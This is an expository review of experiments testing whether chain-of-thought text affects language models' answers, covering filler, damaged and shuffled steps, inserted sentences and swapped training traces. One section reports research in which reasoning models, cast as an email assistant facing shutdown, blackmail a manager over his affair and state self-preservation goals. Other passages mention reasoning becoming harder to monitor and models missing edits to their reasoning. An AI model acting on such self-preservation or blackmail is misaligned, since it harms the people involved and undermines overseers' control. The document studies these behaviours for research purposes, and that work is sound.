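*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares shorter and longer versions of the same reasoning, with the same facts, operations and intermediate values. An algorithm and a language model each checked that the two versions matched.

The study covers four models and eight benchmarks. In 25 of the 32 combinations, the longer version did better on at least one of the two checks, typically by 1 to 4 points. This is a lenient way to count, but it suggests a small benefit from length or wording. The quality of the longer text also mattered. When the researchers hid every number in the reasoning, the longer version's advantage roughly tripled on four arithmetic benchmarks, so the extra prose was not helping only by repeating the numbers.

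In an experiment with quiz questions, naming a person or thing in the reasoning made the model much more likely to give that name as its answer. This suggests one reason extra words can affect accuracy, since they helped when they included the right name and hurt when they included the wrong one. A June 2026 version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* likewise concludes that the reasoning and checking in the extra tokens matter, rather than the number of tokens.

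### Filler as an active treatment

A row of dots can raise a model's accuracy, lower it or break the format of its answers, so it is not always a neutral baseline. The presence effect was about 30 points for DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations, and about −91 points for Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication when the filler was animal names. The measured content effect shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, so it is worth trying several kinds of filler.

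In one of their training experiments, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B reason about two mathematics problems in a single response. It answered the second problem correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting its reasoning about the first problem lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing that reasoning with a single random token reversed the drop, so any token in the gap was enough to maintain accuracy on the second problem.

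If a model is as accurate with filler as with its own reasoning, it did not need the written content to reach that accuracy. The model may still have used the content when it was present, just as someone who can add in their head may follow a written sum. Studies that damage the reasoning instead of removing it test more directly whether the model uses it.

Equal accuracy with filler text does not show that a model did no reasoning, since DeepSeek V3 recalled facts and added them with only a row of dots in place of written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has solved mathematics problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

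## Damaged and shuffled reasoning steps

In a corruption study, the researcher takes a finished chain of thought and introduces errors at its beginning, middle or end, leaving most of it unchanged. The model then reads the question and the damaged chain, and gives an answer. If errors at the end lower accuracy most, it seems natural to conclude that the last steps had the most effect on the answer.

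### The line that states the answer

That conclusion may be wrong if the chain ends with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. Garcia divided each solution into thirds and damaged every usable step in one third, swapping plus for minus or multiplication for division and adding one to the numbers. The damaged steps kept their length and grammar.

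Garcia then repeated the test after replacing only the final answer line with a neutral sentence. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Solution | Intact | Start damaged | Middle damaged | End damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 21.0 |
| Without the answer line | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |

Damaging the end of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was present and by 4 points when it was absent. Without the line, damaging the middle had the largest effect. Garcia says the two formats were matched on 300 problems, but the accuracies listed for the standard format come from 100. The difference between 76 and 4 points is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

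An invented problem, shorter than the ones in the test, shows how the formats differ. Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils away. How many does she have left?

| Format | Steps | Last line |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19 | The answer is 19. |
| Standard, end damaged | 4 × 6 = 24; 25 + 6 = 20 | The answer is 20. |
| Stripped | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19 | The calculation above gives the result. |
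| Stripped, end damaged | 4 × 6 = 24; 25 + 6 = 20 | The calculation above gives the result. |
| Conflicting | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 5 = 19 | The answer is 21. |

A model that answers 20 in the second row may have read only the last line. In the fourth row, a model can still reach 19 by redoing the subtraction from the undamaged 24. Qwen 2.5-3B could answer only 6% of the problems from the question alone, so its 92% must have come largely from what remained of the chain.

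The stripped format does not remove the answer completely, because the 19 still appears as the result of the last calculation. A high score on intact stripped solutions therefore doesn't prove that the model worked anything out. The neutral sentence also takes up part of the final third, which leaves less to damage there.

The replacement sentence can itself cause problems. One version read "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With this sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the correct number on 94 of 100 problems. With a plainer sentence, its accuracy on intact solutions was only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present. Damaging the end of those solutions raised accuracy from 27% to 39%.

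Garcia therefore also examined the 76 problems that this model got right in both formats. Damaging the end of the reasoning lowered accuracy on these by 97 points with the answer line and 11 points without it. This supports the result from the smaller model, but it covers only a quarter of the 300 problems and excludes those the model needed the line to get right.

### Correct steps with a wrong last line

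In the conflicting format, the steps lead to one number and the last line states another, so the model's answer shows more clearly which it followed. The table gives Garcia's results in per cent. Both middle columns cover solutions with a wrong last line.

| Model | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Followed the wrong line | Accuracy, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 | 6 |
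| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33 | 0 | 47 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 2 | 98 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 99 | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 39 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 | 30 |

Apart from Phi-3-mini, which did badly even on correct solutions, the models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line on 63% to 100% of problems. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did so on 1%. It followed the wrong line on only one of the 70 problems it could not solve without a chain, so its ability to solve 30% of the problems alone probably doesn't explain the low rate.

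The fall is real but less steep than the table suggests, because the runs didn't all use the same set-up. When Garcia gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5 the same version of the test, the models followed the wrong line on 59% of problems at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The 100% for the 7-billion model also counts answers with the right digits and a stray minus sign. Excluding those answers lowers the figure to 30%, although the model gave no correct answers under either count.

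Training models to follow instructions does not seem to have caused them to follow the wrong last line. On the same test, Qwen 2.5-7B did so on 90% of problems without this training and 59% with it. The effect also occurs when answers are words instead of numbers. On 150 commonsense questions, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong last line 76% of the time.

Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer on 59% of problems when it appeared at the end of the solution, and on 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

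In another experiment, Garcia combined correct or damaged steps with a correct or wrong last line. With a correct last line, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 100% after correct steps and 95% after damaged ones. With a wrong last line, it scored 40% after correct steps and 2% after damaged ones. Garcia emphasises how much the last line outweighs the steps, but the 38-point difference shows that the model also used the steps. The difference was only 5 points with a correct last line because the model didn't need the steps when that line gave the answer.

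### The question-only control

Corruption studies can also mislead when the problems are too easy. A model that can answer from the question alone may do well no matter how much its reasoning is damaged, because it never needed the reasoning. Its robustness then can't show whether any of the steps matter or which ones do.

Garcia therefore requires a test with no chain at all. The total effect, here accuracy with the intact chain minus accuracy with the question alone, has to be clearly above zero, as judged by a statistical test on the same problems, before the next quantity means anything:

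Positional drop = accuracy with the intact chain − accuracy with one part damaged

Garcia's results on 60 specially written problems show why the order matters. In these problems, the first steps extract the quantities from the question and the last steps do not restate the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18% with the chain and 8% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 60 problems. Damaging the first steps lowered its accuracy to 2%, but the intact chain helped so little that this drop is hard to interpret.

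Phi-3-mini passed the control, with 80% against 23%. Damaging the start lowered its accuracy to 3%, while damaging the middle or end left it at 70% or more. Garcia takes this reversal as evidence that sensitivity follows the location of the answer text. But the first steps contain the quantities needed to calculate the answer, not the answer itself, so this explanation does not quite fit. A better interpretation is that the model used the content of the steps when there was no answer line.

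Phi-3-mini's 3% score with false numbers in the chain is 20 points below its score with no chain. At least 20 points of the 77-point drop therefore came from the false numbers misleading the model rather than from the loss of the true ones.

Garcia proposes three requirements for any corruption study:

1. Run the question-only control and check that the chain improves accuracy.
2. Record where the chain states its final answer, since a fixed position can distort the results.
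3. Damage the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three.

If the chains end with an answer line, Garcia also recommends repeating the whole test without that line. These checks would catch the problem in the first table, but they lack a matched null, so they cannot distinguish the effect of losing a correct step from the harm done by a false one.

### Copying the last number

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The study tested Qwen 2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2-1B and Gemma 2-2B on 500 GSM8K problems. When the models wrote their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number in the reasoning 96–97% of the time. Wrong answers still matched it 91–96% of the time.

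A model that gets its last calculation wrong and accurately reports the result would produce the same match on wrong answers that Liu treats as a sign of copying. Changing the number and checking whether the answer changes with it gives better evidence.

Liu took problems that the models had solved and added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 20" after a solution that had already reached 19. When the planted number was one away from the correct answer, Qwen and Llama each gave it 95% of the time. When it was random, Qwen gave it 88% of the time and Llama 87%. Gemma gave the planted number much less often, 12–19% of the time, on the subset of problems where the method worked properly for it.

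The wording before the number strongly affected how often the models copied it. When a bare number followed the solution, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. With "Note:" in front of it, the rates were 21% and 34%. With "actually it should be" in front, they rose to 77% and 85%. Both models were most likely to copy the number when the text presented it as the answer, so they were not just repeating the latest number they had seen.

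Liu varied the endings of otherwise correct solutions to test whether the steps helped at all. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the number of problems differs slightly between rows.

| What the model read | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps and correct answer | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
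| The same, plus a neutral closing sentence | 46.1 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| No steps | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

For Qwen, replacing the answer with a wrong number lowered accuracy by 92 points, while cutting the solution off before the answer lowered it by only 60. The wrong number itself caused the other 32 points of the drop. A researcher who tried only the wrong number would have concluded that the correct steps were worthless, since accuracy was no better than with no steps at all. When the solution was cut off before the answer, the same steps raised accuracy by 29 points over having no steps.

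Most of these solutions stopped one calculation short of the answer, so the models had little left to work out. Even so, Qwen's 40% suggests caution about the 96% that a related 3-billion-parameter model scored on Garcia's stripped solutions, where the last calculation usually still contained the answer.

Copying was rarer in larger models. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the planted number 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1-8B between 4.5% and 32%, depending on the number. The Qwen figure is hard to reconcile with Garcia's result that the same model followed a wrong last line on at least 59% of problems. The prompts differed, and Liu added a wrong answer without removing the correct one, whereas Garcia replaced the line that stated the correct answer. How often a model follows a false answer therefore depends partly on the test.

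### Steps, lines and words in a new order

Shuffling removes the argument without introducing false statements, but it can also change the answer's position. When Liu shuffled the steps of the solutions, Qwen lost about 32% of the benefit of the chain and Llama about 17%. Keeping the step with the answer at the end and shuffling only the others recovered 99% of Qwen's loss and 93% of Llama's. The loss therefore came mostly from moving the answer rather than from disrupting the order of the argument.

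Order mattered more on logic puzzles with letters as answers. On puzzles with three options, shuffling the steps lowered Qwen's accuracy from 90% to 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

*What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) is another version of the study *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* Before shuffling anything, Wang and Wei removed the sentences that declare the answer. In the main set-up, Qwen3.5-35B wrote the reasoning, and Qwen2.5-14B read it and answered the questions. These came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

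The researchers cut the reasoning into windows of *n* words and shuffled the windows, leaving the words inside each one in order. With two-word windows, "the heart pumps blood to the lungs" might become "to the lungs pumps blood the heart". With one-word windows, only the vocabulary survives. Accuracy over 1,500 questions was as follows:

| Reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.9 |
| All words shuffled | 66.5 |
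| Two-word windows shuffled | 76.5 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.1 |
| Intact | 83.9 |

Wang and Wei measure how much of the benefit of word order each window size restores:

Gap recovery(*n*) = (accuracy with *n*-word windows − accuracy with all words shuffled) / (accuracy with intact reasoning − accuracy with all words shuffled)

For two-word windows this is (76.5 − 66.5) / (83.9 − 66.5), or 57%. The formula leaves out the 15.6 points that the shuffled words had already added over no reasoning. Wikipedia passages of similar topic and length gave almost no benefit on average, so topic and length alone do not explain those points. The shuffled words, however, still included the values the reasoning had calculated.

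The researchers conclude that windows of two or three words recover most of the remaining benefit in many settings, but this depends heavily on the models. When Qwen2.5-14B read its own reasoning on the same benchmark, two-word windows recovered 14% and three-word windows 35%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20% and 42%. Five-word windows, which are still far shorter than a full sentence, recovered more than 80% in all four combinations of models that the researchers tried.

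*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tolerance in three larger models, each reading its own reasoning: OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters). On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, shuffling the lines changed accuracy by no more than one point in any model. The paper reports a loss of under half a point across all three of its subjects, but its figures for programming problems show losses of 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points.

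On the AIME problems, shuffling all the words in the reasoning chain left OLMo and DeepSeek about as accurate as before and lowered GPT-OSS from 91% to 62%. As a control, the researchers replaced each word with one drawn at random from the same chain, in proportion to how often each word appeared there. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

They take this as proof that the models need the original words. But thousands of words drawn this way should give nearly the same mixture as shuffling the original words. Unless the control worked differently from its description, something other than vocabulary must explain the gap.

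Their tests of the answer itself are easier to interpret. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 18 points, to 73%, so this much larger model also relied partly on reading the answer in the reasoning text. But it was not easily misled. Its accuracy did not change when they added the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared.

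### Reading a chain and writing one

In nearly all of these experiments, the model reads a finished chain and then answers. The experiments therefore measure what the model uses from the text when it answers, not what it needed while writing the chain. Similarly, a person might need a page of working to solve a problem but only the last line to report the result.

Garcia examined the writing stage by interrupting models partway through their own solutions. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer to 2% of 200 problems after its first step, 14% after the second and 27% after the third, compared with 56% when it finished. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the same gradual rise. The models therefore reached most of their correct answers only after they began to write. The test doesn't show that they needed those particular steps, because Garcia did not have them write other text of the same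 length for comparison.

When Garcia gave the smaller model, Qwen 2.5-3B, its own correct solutions with a wrong last line, it followed that line 69% of the time, about as often as it did with solutions from elsewhere.

A model that is free to reason before it answers can solve the problem afresh and appear to have recovered the answer from the damaged chain of reasoning. When Chen and colleagues removed the chain completely, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% of the AIME problems right if it could write freely and none if it had to continue directly from "Thus, the answer is". The question-only control therefore has to use the same rule for answering as the tests with damaged chains.

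Lanham and colleagues mixed the two stages in their 2023 experiment, because the model continued writing after the inserted mistake and produced a new ending. The model had no old answer line to copy, so Garcia's objection applies less directly to that test than to studies in which the model reads the whole chain. However, the model might never have written the inserted mistake itself, which raises a separate question about how it responds to text it didn't write.

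## Inserted sentences: foreign text and the model's own alternatives

A sentence inserted into a model's reasoning is off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point, and on-policy if it might have. The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted were probably off-policy. If models respond differently to off-policy text than to their own, a test that relies on it may misidentify which steps matter.

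Macar and colleagues give an example in which a model is trying to prevent its own shutdown and has just considered whether a manager's lover might have his passcode. When the researchers had the model regenerate its next sentence, it produced "However, that's speculative," which is on-policy. If a researcher had instead typed "Actually, I'm not sure about this," that sentence would also have expressed doubt, but it would have been off-policy because it did not come from what the model was likely to write there. The same words could be on-policy at a different point in the text.

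### Steering a model away from blackmail

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that a manager called Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The blackmail experiments used four open reasoning models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. A second scenario was about whistleblowing.

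The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage such behaviour. These expressed doubt, raised ethics or consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, the researchers followed these steps:

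1. Choose a position in the chain of thought. They started with the five positions where rewriting the sentence changed the outcome most, and later repeated the test at random positions.
2. Have the model write a batch of candidates for the next sentence, given everything before it.
3. Keep the candidates with the intended meaning, such as doubt. A program judges this by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.
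4. Insert one of these sentences, let the model continue, and compare how often it chooses blackmail with and without the insertion.

The effects of all three kinds of foreign sentence clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects, mostly in the intended direction. For some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely, though the typical effect was smaller. Inserting sentences at random positions gave a similar pattern.

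The researchers also looked at what the model wrote right after each insertion. The table shows the percentage of insertions after which the model changed its plan, and then the percentage that had no visible effect. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7 / 24.5 | 78.5 / 14.0 | 64.7 / 9.2 |
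| From another model | 64.2 / 26.1 | 70.5 / 25.7 | 49.9 / 24.2 |
| Same model, other run | 62.0 / 27.6 | 77.8 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 22.5 |
| Resampled | 67.4 / 11.4 | 87.4 / 7.1 | 55.1 / 32.3 |

In the blackmail scenario, foreign sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones, so the model immediately ignoring foreign sentences can't explain most of the difference in outcomes. The researchers examined only the next 128 characters, so the model may have returned to its old plan later. A change of plan can also move the model toward blackmail. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and began considering how to use his affair against him.

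Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. "However, that's speculative" is an objection to a particular idea, whereas a stock expression of doubt could refer to anything. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the probabilities the model assigned to words and had it compose sentences. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so using likely words was not enough.

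The blackmail results are not a general rule about foreign text, because the same advantage does not appear on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. There, handwritten sentences changed the model's approach more often than resampled ones, which had no visible effect in almost a third of cases. But when the size of the local change was scored from 0 to 5, resampled sentences scored highest, at 3.84, and handwritten ones lowest, at 3.49. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

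### Ignored, contradicted or restored

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of foreign text to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a step that does not fit. Error correction can make a necessary step appear to have no effect. Suppose a solution needs the result 4 × 6 = 24, and a researcher replaces that step with a sentence about rainforests. If the model ignores the sentence, recalculates 24 and gives the right answer, the measured content effect is zero, even though the answer depended on the calculation.

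*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports this kind of recovery in nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, cut each solution off at one of five points, altered the last remaining step, and let the model continue eight times. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts.

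One problem was to find a two-digit number. When the researchers inserted a Wikipedia passage about slavery, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that the passage was about the Civil War and returned to the problem. When they inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation. When they inserted unrelated reasoning about biased training data, it followed that reasoning for a while before noticing that it had gone off track.

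The extra work showed up in the length of the reasoning, which accuracy does not measure. Not counting the inserted text, a Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning at least 53% longer in all nine models, while a correct step from another model made it less than 14% longer in eight of them.

Rewriting the earlier reasoning in another model's words preserved its meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting nonsense. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in these models' reasoning expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences, but after the rewriting it was only 8%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover. The comparison is uneven because the rewriting altered everything before the cut, while the other changes altered one step.

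Deleting a step has the same problem, since the model may write the missing idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore rewrite from the deleted sentence onwards and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If they find one, they rewrite from there, and so on until the idea stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then measure its importance using only the runs in which the idea never returned:

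Importance = D(outcomes when the idea never appears ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The outcomes are six types of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, and inserting more of them barely changed the rate of blackmail, even when they were on-policy. The models presented survival as their reason, but stating it had little effect on what they did. A goal of survival could still have affected the decision without appearing in the text.

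Sentences that set out a plan had higher importance, but the method partly guarantees this. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without planning one, so choosing runs with no such plan after the edit selects for outcomes other than blackmail. This problem affects the self-preservation result less, because a model can plan blackmail without mentioning its survival.

### Whether models notice the edit

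Four reasoning models were usually poor at detecting tampering with their reasoning, so detection may not explain why foreign sentences have little effect. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They altered half of the chains, warned the models that tampering was possible, and asked whether it had happened. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not distinguishable from it. On two of the three question sets, this was mostly true even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

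In another test, the researchers told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On questions from MMLU-Pro, the models located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% (GPT-OSS) and 89.5% (Qwen) of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits for every model.

The rainforest sentence was easy to spot because it had nothing to do with the questions. When the researchers inserted a sentence that was on topic but did not follow from the previous step, detection accuracy fell below chance. The doubts and questions in the blackmail experiment are more like this second kind, so it is unlikely that the models dismissed them because they recognised tampering.

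A model can also return to its own view without reporting that its reasoning was altered. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about trivial preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then started the model's reasoning with an argument for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from that argument 49% of the time. When asked afterwards, it identified the text as foreign in 35% of cases, and it never called its own text foreign. In about a quarter of all cases, it moved back towards its usual answer but still said the inserted text was its own.

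With more explicit prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of these edits, so the modest results for the four open models do not hold for every model. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Their resistance depended instead on whether the text argued against their usual preference. Wang and colleagues tested Opus with visible text marked as thinking, which may not work the same way as its hidden reasoning.

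### Foreign text that did change the answer

Off-policy text does not always have a weak effect on answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 queries asking for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each query, one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared in the model's answer. They then inserted a hint into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out.

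Each hint also contained a reason. In the extreme version, the reason was that Einstein was a human and "I HATE HUMAN". In the plausible version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The table shows the percentage of samples in which the expected item still appeared, with 100 samples per query in each condition.

| Model | No hint | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
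| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

These models would have been very unlikely to write the extreme hint themselves, yet they usually followed it. Hao and colleagues rightly conclude that the reasoning text affects the answer, but their experiment does not show that the stated reason does. Qwen3-235B omitted the item about equally often whether the reason was hatred of humanity or a minor concern about reputation, so the instruction probably accounted for most of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme version more often, but that version also used capital letters, "must" instead of "should", and a repeated order at the end. A hint with the instruction and no reason, or with a reason taken from another query, would have separated the effect of the reason from that of the instruction.

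The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of responses after extreme hints and in 14% to 71% after plausible ones. They often gave another explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. If the researchers asked this after every hinted response, as they describe, some of the lists still included the item, so there was no omission to explain.

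The biggest difference from the blackmail experiment is probably how specific the inserted text was. "NO Einstein" states the exact change to make, while the model can still answer "yes" to "But is that ethical?" The hint also came before the model had chosen its list, and a list without Einstein is still a reasonable answer. In the blackmail scenario, earlier reasoning and a prompt full of emails may lead the model to return to its plan.

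Low stakes alone do not seem to explain the compliance, since Opus 4.5 resisted about half of the arguments against its trivial preferences. But Opus is a different model, and it received arguments instead of orders. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same models on both tasks, inserting both direct instructions and open-ended doubts in each. A large effect from an order to change the answer would not be surprising in that experiment, because Hao and colleagues found that the same order also worked in the user's message.

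### The cost of on-policy replacement

Resampling avoids some of these problems, but it takes a lot of compute. For the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought from each model and generated 100 continuations from every sentence, so a chain of 150 sentences would need 15,000 continuations. They name this heavy use of compute as the method's main limitation.

Rare ideas require even more sampling. If a model would raise an ethical objection at a given point once in 200 attempts, collecting ten such objections takes about 2,000 attempts. If it would never raise one there, no on-policy version exists, and the researcher has to insert foreign text or leave the question untested.

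An on-policy substitute is also not random in the way needed to isolate the effect of a sentence's content, because it comes from the same model in the same situation and often contains the same plan. If the original sentence suggests emailing Kyle and the replacement suggests threatening him by phone, the model may choose blackmail either way. The results would then differ little, even if the model needed some such plan to choose blackmail. Resampling measures the effect of a sentence relative to the model's likely alternatives, not the full effect of its content.

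## Training on worked solutions from other problems

The experiments so far changed the text that a trained model reads. Researchers can also change the text that a model learns from. They keep each training question with its correct answer but replace the worked solution between them with one from another problem. A swapped trace is a worked solution attached to the wrong problem. This method resembles swapping explanations between the examples in a prompt, but the model trains on thousands of mismatched examples, which changes the model itself.

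A model trained on this data learns to write worked solutions to problems other than the one it was given. Given a new maze, for instance, it writes out a search of a different maze and then a path through the new one. If it finds as many correct paths as a model trained on matching solutions, it didn't need matching solutions to learn the task.

In this version, the no-reason condition is a model trained only on questions and answers. The presence effect is accuracy after training on swapped traces minus accuracy after training without traces. The content effect is accuracy after training on correct traces minus accuracy after training on swapped ones.

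### Searches of the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They chose mazes because a program can check every step of the working. The worked solutions came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored from, and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest score:

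Score = steps taken from the start + estimated distance to the goal

The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* closes the chosen cell, opens its free neighbours and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The trace records each action. A line such as "close 2 3 c0 c6" means A* closed the cell in column 2, row 3, which is 0 steps from the start and an estimated 6 from the goal.

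A checking program replays each trace on its maze and counts it as valid if it breaks none of the algorithm's rules. A trace breaks the rules if, for example, it opens a wall or closes a cell that was never open. Trace validity is the share of traces that pass.

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, and their only training was on 50,000 mazes. Wilson's algorithm generated these mazes, which have no loops. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind for which the model gave a correct path. For the model trained on correct traces, the fourth column shows how many of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

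| Test mazes | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Of these, valid traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, as in training | 4.0 | 50.1 | 95.2 | 51.6 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 2.1 | 49.7 | 96.2 | 51.9 |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 2.8 | 30.8 | 82.1 | 41.7 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| Searchformer-style (random walls) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

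On the familiar mazes, the presence effect was 47.6 points and the content effect was −1.5. Traces from the wrong maze helped as much as traces from the right one, and often helped more on unfamiliar mazes. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, because its training taught it to write about other mazes.

The study's 2026 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, used ten times as many training mazes. For models trained and tested on Searchformer-style mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, and from 64.9% to 86.8% in a second run with different starting values.

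Errors in the traces suggest one reason why models trained on correct traces could do worse. About a third of the traces these models produced were too malformed for the checker to parse, compared with 4–10% after training on swapped traces. Such errors would mislead a model that has learned to take its path from the trace, but not one that has learned to ignore it. If this is right, the models trained on correct traces did depend on their traces.

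Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was lower with a mixture than when the traces were all correct or all swapped. In these runs, models trained on 50,000 mazes scored 64.7% on Wilson mazes when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% when half were, and 60.0% when three quarters were. The 50–52% in the table above comes from earlier runs with shorter training, so it can't be used to measure the drop.

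The dip is hard to explain if the content of a trace doesn't matter, because mixing correct and swapped traces, which have the same form, should then do no harm. Perhaps a model trained on correct traces learns to read its path off the trace, one trained on swapped traces learns to find the path without the trace, and one trained on a mixture learns neither method well.

Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces, changed the models' ranking. The three mixed models rose to 82.5%, 87.9% and 91.2%, and the one with the most swapped traces scored highest. The share of that model's correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 30% to 13%.

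### A problem about manatees

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on arithmetic and got a different result. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems together with their solutions. In one of its problems:

- each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut);
- each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea;
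- each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees;
- each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The walruses are irrelevant. All numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 21 + 18 gives 16 instead of 39.

The table shows shortened versions of three kinds of training trace for this problem, with the quantities in brackets. A model wrote the swapped trace for an unrelated problem about sharks' bones.

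| Trace | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | w = 18 (ilea per manatee); A = 3 + w = 21 (manatees per marsh); Q = A = 21 (glands per manatee); m = Q + w = 16 (organs per manatee); z = A × m = 14 (organs per marsh) | 14 |
| Swapped | b = 0 (ingredients in canned peas); p = b = 0 (chicken wings in canned broth); m = p = 0 (ingredients in canned broth) | 14 |
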